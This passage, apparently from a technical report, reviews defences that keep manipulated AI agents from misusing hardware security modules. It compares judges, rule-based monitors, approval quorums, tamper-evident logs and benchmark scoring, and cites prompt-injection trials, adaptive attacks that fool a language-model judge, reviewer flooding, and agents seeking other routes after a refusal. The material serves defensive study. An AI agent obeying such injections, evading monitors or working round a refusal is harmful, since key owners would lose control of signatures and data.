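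The difference grows when many agents sign at once. With 20 agents and the emulator, a request took 168 ms on average without the judge, and the prototype completed about 19 requests a second. With the judge, it completed about 0.8 a second however many agents were waiting, because a single model on one graphics card handled the requests one at a time. The average wait with 20 agents was 23.6 seconds.

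At 0.8 requests a second, one judge can still screen about 69,000 a day, far more than the release assistant needs. An HSM that receives a million commands a day averages 11.6 a second and would need about 15 such judges. Sambrook and Sovio intend their system only for infrequent, valuable signatures.

### What the prototype ran on

All the attack trials used SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM but offers no physical protection. Sambrook and Sovio also ran their software tests and speed measurements on one Infineon TPM model, but they didn't test a production HSM.

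Using a TPM instead of a manufacturer's HSM matters little for the refusals, because the prototype refuses a mismatched file before the device receives anything. It matters more for the rest of the system. For example, the TPM's PKCS#11 library offered no symmetric keys, so Sambrook and Sovio had to change how they encrypted their table of key identifiers. A manufacturer's HSM could differ in other ways, including its session limits and behaviour under load.

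The study is a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The researchers took the injection template and MCPTox from other sources, but they chose the attacker goals and wrote the most successful tool descriptions themselves. The attacks didn't adapt to the defence, apart from the change of file name. The study is good evidence that a payload commitment can work with PKCS#11 and has only minor drawbacks, but much weaker evidence about the checks that apply when there is no commitment.

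### Refusing everything also gives zero

Another preprint, first published in the same month, shows why an attack success rate of zero means little without figures for how much legitimate work the defence blocks. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents that could delete files. In one experiment, attacks succeeded in 18.5% of 750 trials without a defence and in none of 750 under full enforcement. But full enforcement also blocked every harmless request from a user or a tool for a privileged action.

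The defence filtered requests by their source label before the model saw them. Leong attributes the zero to this filtering. An HSM that refused all commands would also score zero.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured both sides more carefully in *KAIROS*. Their monitor, Kairos, surrounds the virtual machine in which an agent runs. It releases an action at once if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a source the owner trusts. It can hold other actions while the agent continues with provisional results, and a separate language model then decides whether to release the held actions.

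With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's 629 attack cases from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything its rules didn't clear, security stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

These results come from a single run of each configuration, with an adapter connecting Kairos to simulated tools instead of the virtual machine. Kairos would also be less useful for signatures than for file changes. If the release assistant needs a signature for its next step, Kairos can't hold the signature back until it has checked how the assistant uses it.

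Hempel and colleagues rank defences by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. The undefended agent completed 82.7% of tasks and resisted 53.0% of attacks, so it scores 43.8%. CaMeL, a much stricter defence, stopped all but 0.2% of attacks but completed only 38.0% of tasks, so it scores 37.9% and ranks below the undefended agent. The owner of a release key would probably reject this ranking, because a malicious release does far more harm than an unfinished task.

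### Permitted actions for the wrong purpose

Leong's second experiment is closer to the problem of the release assistant. A monitor outside the model accepted only records with a valid authentication code and allowed deletions only within the folder that a token permitted. The experiment used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside a permitted folder was deleted in the 1,350 trials.

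In 42 of these trials, an authenticated record contained malicious instructions to delete something inside the permitted folder. The deletion went ahead in 31 of them. The monitor applied its rules correctly, but the rules couldn't distinguish a deletion induced by an attacker from one the owner wanted. The release assistant's allow-list has the same weakness, though a payload commitment largely removes it.

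The experiment also showed that a rule's effectiveness depends on what it examines. In 34 attempts, the attack used a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed them all. The monitor refused them all because it followed each link before checking the path.

Leong describes the experiment as a test of whether the checks work correctly, not of whether they withstand a determined attacker. The October 2026 revision withdraws several claims from the original, including that the code was public, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

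### Known attacks and unfamiliar ones

AEGIS, the firewall whose checking server searches tool calls for attack patterns, blocked all 48 attacks in its own test. Yuan and colleagues collected the attacks from documented techniques, such as database injection and access to sensitive files. AEGIS also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries whose use of OR resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 ms.

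These figures show that the patterns match the attacks they were designed for. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that another set of fixed rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from outside the project, although nobody had designed those actions to evade the rules.

A language model can apply a policy to cases that no pattern covers. Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, in *InfrastructureSentinel*, tested a "guardian" model that reads policies in plain English and checks an agent's work at four points, from the user's message to the result of the action. They report these detection rates:

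| Type of attack | No guardrail | A separate model as a simple filter | InfrastructureSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5% | 60% | over 90% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2% | 25% | over 85% |
| Tool poisoning | 10% | 15% | over 88% |
| Command injection | 15% | 50% | over 76% |
| Breach of a policy that depends on context | 0% | 20% | over 50% |

The guardian did worst on policies that depend on context, such as a rule that allows large deletions only at weekends. A few lines of ordinary code would enforce that rule more reliably. Context-dependent policies are the main reason to use a language model, and they are also the closest to an owner's question about whether a signature is authorised.

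The evidence is also thin, because Kumar and colleagues don't say how many attacks they tried or which model served as the guardian. They report that the guardian blocked under 10% of legitimate requests. For an HSM with a million commands a day, a rate near 10% would mean almost 100,000 wrong refusals.

### What each test counts as success

The headline figures look comparable, but they measure different things:

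| Test | What counts as a failure of the defence | Failures | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sambrook and Sovio | The agent gets the attacker's file signed or reveals the key | 0 of 144 | 10 of 10 attempted tasks succeeded |
| Leong, second experiment | A file outside the permitted folder disappears | 0 of 1,350 | 120 of 150 authorised deletions succeeded |
| Yuan and colleagues | The firewall doesn't block a malicious call | 0 of 48 | 6 of 500 harmless calls blocked |
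| Hempel and colleagues | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | 2.7% | 85.1% of tasks completed |
| Kumar and colleagues | The guardrail doesn't identify and block an attack | Under 10% to under 50%, by type | Under 10% of requests blocked |

(Most of the 30 failed deletions in Leong's experiment came from a limit on the length of the models' answers. With a higher limit, 144 of 150 succeeded.)

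If a test measures whether the attacker achieves the final goal, the defence looks better when the model ignores an injection. Counting blocked calls instead excludes the effect of the model's own resistance, but it also misses any harm that requires several harmless-looking calls.

The scoring rule can greatly change the measured success rate of attacks. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. The rule chosen in advance required a deletion call aimed at the protected folder or something inside it, and 1.21% of trials, averaged across models, met it. The rate rose to 12.9% when calls aimed at a parent folder also counted, and to 20.2% when any deletion call did.

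Even AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, can miscount successful attacks. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, compared the benchmark's scores with the calls that actually ran. In the Slack messaging tasks, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of attacks on a Llama model as successful although no malicious call had run. It also missed some harm, such as injected instructions in the banking tasks that diverted payments to recipients the user already knew. For an HSM, it would be simpler and more useful to count the signatures the device issued on content that nobody had approved.

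*Sapien* (2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and that every check by a language model passes, so the result doesn't depend on the model's resistance. An automated search then looks for any sequence of calls that the policy permits and that achieves the attacker's goal. The release assistant's allow-list would fail this test immediately. With a payload commitment, the search would find no way to get the attacker's file signed.

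*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) also separates the two questions. It tests its checks with a simulated agent and measures how often real open models obey an injection. Its measures include how many requests per task go to a person, which matters for staffing the approvals.

### Language-model judges or fixed rules?

The best argument for a judge is that strict rules block a lot of legitimate work. In the Kairos test, adding both a judge and the ability to hold actions doubled the share of tasks the agent completed, with no measurable loss of security. In harmless runs, the rules still decided 83% of the actions and the judge handled the rest. Using the judge increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 17.7%. A judge can also apply policies that specialists write in ordinary language, without a programmer to translate them.

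The main argument for fixed rules is that an attacker can't use persuasive text to change what they allow. But Kairos's judge has to read untrusted text to decide whether an action is justified. When an automated attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful injections exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The judge mistook the attacker's instructions in that document for the user's own. Hempel and colleagues expect an attacker who knows the judge to succeed more often.

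Fixed rules also make it easier to see why a request passed. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that makes its decisions without a language model. It grants permission based only on the operator's declarations and recorded approvals, never on text that the agent has read, and it stores the evidence for each decision.

However, the fixed rules in these tests work very differently. AEGIS's patterns are meant to match attacks, so they can miss a new one, as a judge can. With a payload commitment, the content is checked only against what was approved, so a new kind of attack is no harder to detect than an old one.

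The rule suggested for contracts, that a language model may refuse or escalate but never approve, therefore suits the release key as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) similarly recommends keeping fixed checks in control of agents that modify themselves and using a language model as an adviser. Kairos gives its judge more power by letting it release actions that the rules didn't clear. That is easier to justify for the support team's agent, because nobody can list in advance every customer record it will need to decrypt. A wrong decision might expose one customer's record, and a quota could limit how many an attacker obtained.

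## What should happen to a command the layer cannot decide?

A payload commitment lets the layer decide whether the release assistant may sign the build of version 4.2, but the layer has no conclusive check for some other commands. For example, a user may have asked an agent to sign whatever in an inbox needs signing, an anomaly detector may flag a security fix at 03:00, or a language-model judge may answer "unsure". The layer can refuse such a command, hold it for a fixed time, or ask one person or several to decide.

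### Matching the response to the damage

The right response depends on how much harm a wrong command could do and whether the owner could undo it. For the software company's HSM, a reasonable policy might be:

| Undecided command | Could the owner undo a mistake? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Generate an ordinary key | Yes, by deleting it before anything depends on it | Ask one person |
| Decrypt one customer's record | No, but the harm stays with one customer | Ask one person |
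| Sign a release with R | Only partly, since customers may already have installed it | Ask two people |
| Unwrap a key or change a key's attributes | Not if an attacker has already used the change to extract another key | Ask several people |
| Wrap K | No | Refuse an agent, and ask several people about a planned backup |
| Delete a key | Only from a backup | Ask several people, then wait |
| Initialise the device or set a PIN | Sometimes, with the security officer's help | Refuse an agent |

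Refusal does little harm if people have another way to get the work done. When the layer refuses the urgent fix, the release manager can check the build, register its hash as a commitment and have the assistant ask again, so that nobody has to judge the assistant's request.

But refusing every doubtful command can halt a business. If an update to the support software changes the format of its decrypt requests so that the layer no longer recognises them, the support team loses access to every customer's record. A certificate authority can tolerate even less delay, because it must sign a new list of revoked certificates before the old one expires, and some software rejects valid certificates if it can't get a current list. The owner should identify such commands in advance and write narrow rules that permit them, so that they never depend on somebody answering a prompt.

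### Waiting before a key disappears

A delay helps if the work can wait and someone is likely to notice the problem in the meantime. Deleting a key usually meets both conditions, but the PKCS#11 command for it takes effect immediately.

Cloud key services impose a waiting period before they permanently delete a key. In AWS KMS, a customer schedules the deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, with 30 as the default. The key stops working at once, but an authorised person can cancel the deletion until the period ends. Azure Key Vault keeps deleted keys for 7 to 90 days. A vault's owner should switch on purge protection, because without it a user with the right permission can destroy a deleted key before the period ends.

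An attacker who schedules the deletion of K therefore causes an immediate outage, which the company will notice and can reverse. A key that nobody uses for months, such as one that protects old archives, would be a better target. The company needs an alert for every scheduled deletion, sent to people the agent can't impersonate. It can also set a minimum wait in AWS's policies, so that an attacker can't choose seven days instead of 30.

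A validation layer can give the company's own HSM the same protection. When it receives a delete command, it blocks all use of the key, alerts the owner and forwards the command only after the waiting period.

### Approval by a quorum

A quorum is the minimum number of authorised people who must approve a command. AWS CloudHSM, a service that rents HSMs to customers, can enforce a quorum inside the device. AWS's list of operations that a quorum can cover includes managing the HSM's users, signing, wrapping, unwrapping, sharing a key and changing its attributes. The list doesn't include decrypting or deleting, so a validation layer would have to hold those commands for approval itself.

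The procedure, which AWS explains most fully for an older tool that manages users, works as follows:

1. Each officer creates a key pair and registers the public key with the HSM. The officers also set the minimum number of approvals.
2. The officer who wants to act requests a token from the HSM. This is a small file with a number, the officer's name and the type of operation.
3. Officers approve the request by signing the token's SHA-256 hash with their private keys, outside the HSM.
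4. The requester submits the token and the signatures, and the HSM approves the token if there are enough of them.
5. The requester runs one command, after which the token is no longer valid. It also lapses if the requester logs out.

In AWS's example, the requester's own signature on the token counts as one of the two approvals. If an agent could request tokens and also held an approval key, a quorum of two would require approval from only one person.

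The token also covers a type of operation instead of one exact command. With a token for user management, an officer can create a user, delete one or change a password, so colleagues who thought they were approving a new account may have approved a deletion. For signatures, AWS's *Generate a signature with the ECDSA mechanism in CloudHSM CLI* lists the data and the signed token as separate inputs. Before relying on this quorum for R, the company should test whether a token approved for one file also works for another.

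According to AWS, lowering the quorum in the current tool takes as many approvals as the quorum already requires, so one administrator can't get around a quorum of two by first reducing it to one.

#### Rules for each key

Securosys' *Authorization Policy*, from a Swiss HSM manufacturer, describes a more flexible system in which the HSM enforces separate rules for using a key, blocking it, unblocking it and changing the rules. Each rule can combine groups of approvers, their quorums and a waiting period. A policy for R might be:

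```
use:            2 of 4 release managers
                or 3 of 5 directors, after 24 hours
block:          anomaly detector, or any 1 release manager
unblock:        2 of 4 release managers
change policy:  4 of 5 directors
```

The second line covers the case where most of the release managers are away. The 24-hour wait gives the others time to block the key if the directors' approvals turn out to be stolen. An anomaly detector can safely have the power to block because a false alarm only causes a delay.

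An empty rule in such a policy permits the operation unconditionally. If a company wrote a strict rule for using R but left the rule for changing the policy empty, the strict rule would protect very little. The company also has to choose this kind of policy when it creates the key, because Securosys doesn't allow it to be added later.

A larger quorum makes an attack harder but an accidental lock-out more likely. If releases require two of five approvers, an attacker needs two people's keys, and the company can manage with three approvers absent. If releases require four, the attacker needs four people's keys, but two absences stop all releases.

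#### A quorum at login

Some quorums protect only the login. On Thales's Luna HSMs, custodians can split a role's login secret across physical keys so that several custodians must be present to log in. Thales considers it impractical to use a physical key every time an ordinary application needs access, so the device can store the custodians' secrets and let the application log in with a password. Once the custodians have opened the partition, a manipulated agent could send commands for days without anyone approving them.

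### What the approver has to see

An approval gives little protection if the approver can't tell what he is approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if the person "can independently see into the loop". The paper covers agents in general, but its condition rules out a common arrangement for HSMs, where the agent itself asks for permission in its chat window. An attacker who controls the agent can make it describe his file as the approved build.

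The layer should therefore write the request from the content that it has parsed and send it directly to a device the agent can't control. For a security fix, the release manager might see this:

```
request:   8841, valid once, until 14:35
caller:    release-assistant
command:   sign with R, RSA-PSS, SHA-256
file:      ledger-app 4.2.1, windows-x64
sha256:    b90d27aa...
source:    main repository, commit 7be230
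changes:   4 source files since 4.2.0
warning:   no payload commitment
```

If he agrees, his device signs the complete record with his approval key. The layer verifies the signature, checks that nobody has used request 8841 before, and compares every field with the command it is holding. It then sends the HSM its own copy of that command. The approval is not valid for any other file, key or mechanism. Similarly, an example policy in Thales's CipherTrust key manager ties a quorum of three to a fingerprint of the action, the resource and the proposed changes.

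This binding matters because the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes from earlier research. Bybit's signers lost control of a reserve wallet in this way.

The record should include the full hash, but people shouldn't have to compare hashes by eye. Many would check only the first four and last four characters. Those eight characters have about 4.3 billion (16^8) possible values, so an attacker with a good graphics card could make a malicious file that matches them, probably within minutes. The layer should compare the whole hash and display the result.

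The command alone may also give the approver too little information. For example, a request to wrap key K under key W looks like a routine backup. The approver needs to know that the same agent created W four minutes ago and that W can also decrypt. The approver doesn't need the agent's explanation of why the request is urgent, so the layer should leave it out or clearly mark it as untrusted.

A small device with its own screen is the safest display because it runs little software. A phone is more convenient and still separate from the agent's computer. A web page in the manager's browser is a poor choice if the agent can operate that browser.

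### The scheme from IBM, Auth0 and Yubico

In March 2026, IBM, the identity-management company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, announced a scheme for approving agents' actions. As Yubico and IBM's Naveen Kaul describe it, an IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether it is routine. If it isn't, Auth0's software sends the person responsible a request through a separate channel, with a description such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, that person also has to tap a YubiKey, which proves that someone with the key is present.

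The separate channel and the specific description are good features, and the tap prevents an attacker who has only stolen a password from approving requests remotely. But a YubiKey has no screen, so the approver must trust whatever phone or computer displays the request. Kaul doesn't explain which component writes the description, or whether the tap signs the exact transfer or only confirms the approver's identity.

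Yubico may be closing part of this gap. Its newer firmware can prove that a physically present person approved a specific action, according to Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows*, but the signing extension it uses is still in developer preview.

The evidence for the scheme comes from its vendors. Neither Kaul's account nor the nearly identical one from IBM reports a test against attackers, a rate of mistaken approvals or any use with an HSM.

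### What happens when people approve all day

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

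Reviewers can make mistakes well before they are exhausted. A preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), asked participants to approve or refuse an agent's actions as they came up. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that exceeded the task (40.3%), although each participant saw only seven such actions. Having users write their own rules in advance was no better, and in the initial sample of 94 participants it blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking each time. The participants weren't HSM custodians, who may well be more careful, but there is little direct evidence about custodians.

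If two independent reviewers each approved 40% of bad requests, both would approve only 16% of them. The real figure is probably higher, because two people who read the same misleading description are likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose the support team's agent sends one reviewer 200 doubtful requests a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 100 minutes, which a company could manage, but 30 seconds is hardly enough to check why an agent needs a customer's record, let alone to read a contract. At five minutes each, the reviews would take almost 17 hours a day, enough to occupy two people full time.

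Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue might do to such a reviewer. The probability of catching a dangerous request is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the number a person can review before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. If one malicious request were hidden at random among the 200, the reviewer would catch it about 38% of the time.

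Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. With C = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64%. Both numbers are high because the actions were deliberately hard to classify. The result also depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in real people. Turan's model also optimistically assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes.

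### Flooding the reviewer

An attacker can deliberately tire the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack had no chance of success until the attacker had added about 100.

Attackers have used this method against people who approve logins on their phones. In 2022, someone with an Uber contractor's stolen password kept triggering approval requests until the contractor accepted one. Agents may also produce repeated approval requests, though fewer, without any attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for other routes after a refusal, and each route may need another approval.

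Flooding can also block legitimate requests. If approval requests expire after five minutes, as in AEGIS and Parallax, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can answer only ten in that time. An attacker who submits ten harmless requests just before the release assistant asks for a signature may prevent the release.

To limit the reviewer's load, the layer could forward at most ten requests a day from each agent, refuse the rest and alert the owner, who should then investigate the agent instead of judging its requests one by one. Each reviewer's total must also be capped, because six agents with ten requests each would bring the reviewer in Turan's model to the 60th request, where he catches only 30% of attacks.

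An attacker can use up the allowance to stop legitimate work, so releases that the manager starts himself, from his own computer, should not count towards it. The layer should also record refusals and automatically reject identical requests.

Some coding tools reduce approval prompts by letting the user approve a whole session. This would be dangerous for R, since permission to sign for the next hour would cover the attacker's file. Registering commitments in advance or writing a narrower rule would be a better way to avoid the prompt.

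### Logs that reveal tampering

Some wrong commands will still get through, and the owner then needs a reliable record of what the HSM did. An intruder who controls the layer's host may delete the entries that incriminate him. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry₁), h₂ = H(h₁, entry₂), h₃ = H(h₂, entry₃), and so on.

If someone changes the second entry, h₂ and every later hash change too. An intruder could still recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end, so the layer has to regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the intruder can't alter. If the intruder then changes an entry covered by that hash, the chain will no longer match it, but entries added since can still be falsified.

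For each command, the layer should record the caller, the parsed content, the rule that applied, any approvals and the result, but not decrypted data or keys. It should write the entry before contacting the HSM so that a crash can't leave a signature without a record.

The owner can then compare this log with the HSM's own audit log, if the device keeps one. If the HSM has used R three times and the layer has recorded only two signatures, someone has bypassed the layer. The owner has to compare the logs often, since DigiNotar's comparison came nine days after the first rogue certificate.

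Certificate authorities now publish the certificates they issue in public logs, under a system called Certificate Transparency. Google, for example, can search the logs for certificates it never ordered. Each log arranges its hashes in a tree, so proving that it contains a particular certificate among a million takes only about 20 hashes. An authority can still sign a rogue certificate, but using it secretly is much harder.

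### What the owner can still repair

How useful an alert is after execution depends on the command. If an attacker has created a new key, deleting it may be enough, provided he hasn't used it to wrap anything. If he has deleted a key, the company can restore it from a backup.

Revoking a certificate repairs some of the damage from a wrong signature. It works best when signatures carry a trusted timestamp, because the owner can then invalidate only those made after the break-in, as Adobe did. But many programs check for revocation late or not at all, and revocation doesn't remove malware that a customer has already installed.

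No command can recall an exported key. If K leaks, the company has to re-encrypt its data and delete the old copies, and the attacker can still read any copies he has taken. A decrypted record can't be recalled either, and the company can do little more than inform the customer.

A settled payment is outside the owner's control too. Bangladesh Bank recovered one of its stolen transfers because another bank queried it on the way. Once money has reached a thief's account and left again, the owner depends on other banks, the police and the courts to recover it. A cryptocurrency transfer is even harder to reverse, because there is usually no bank between the sender and the thief.
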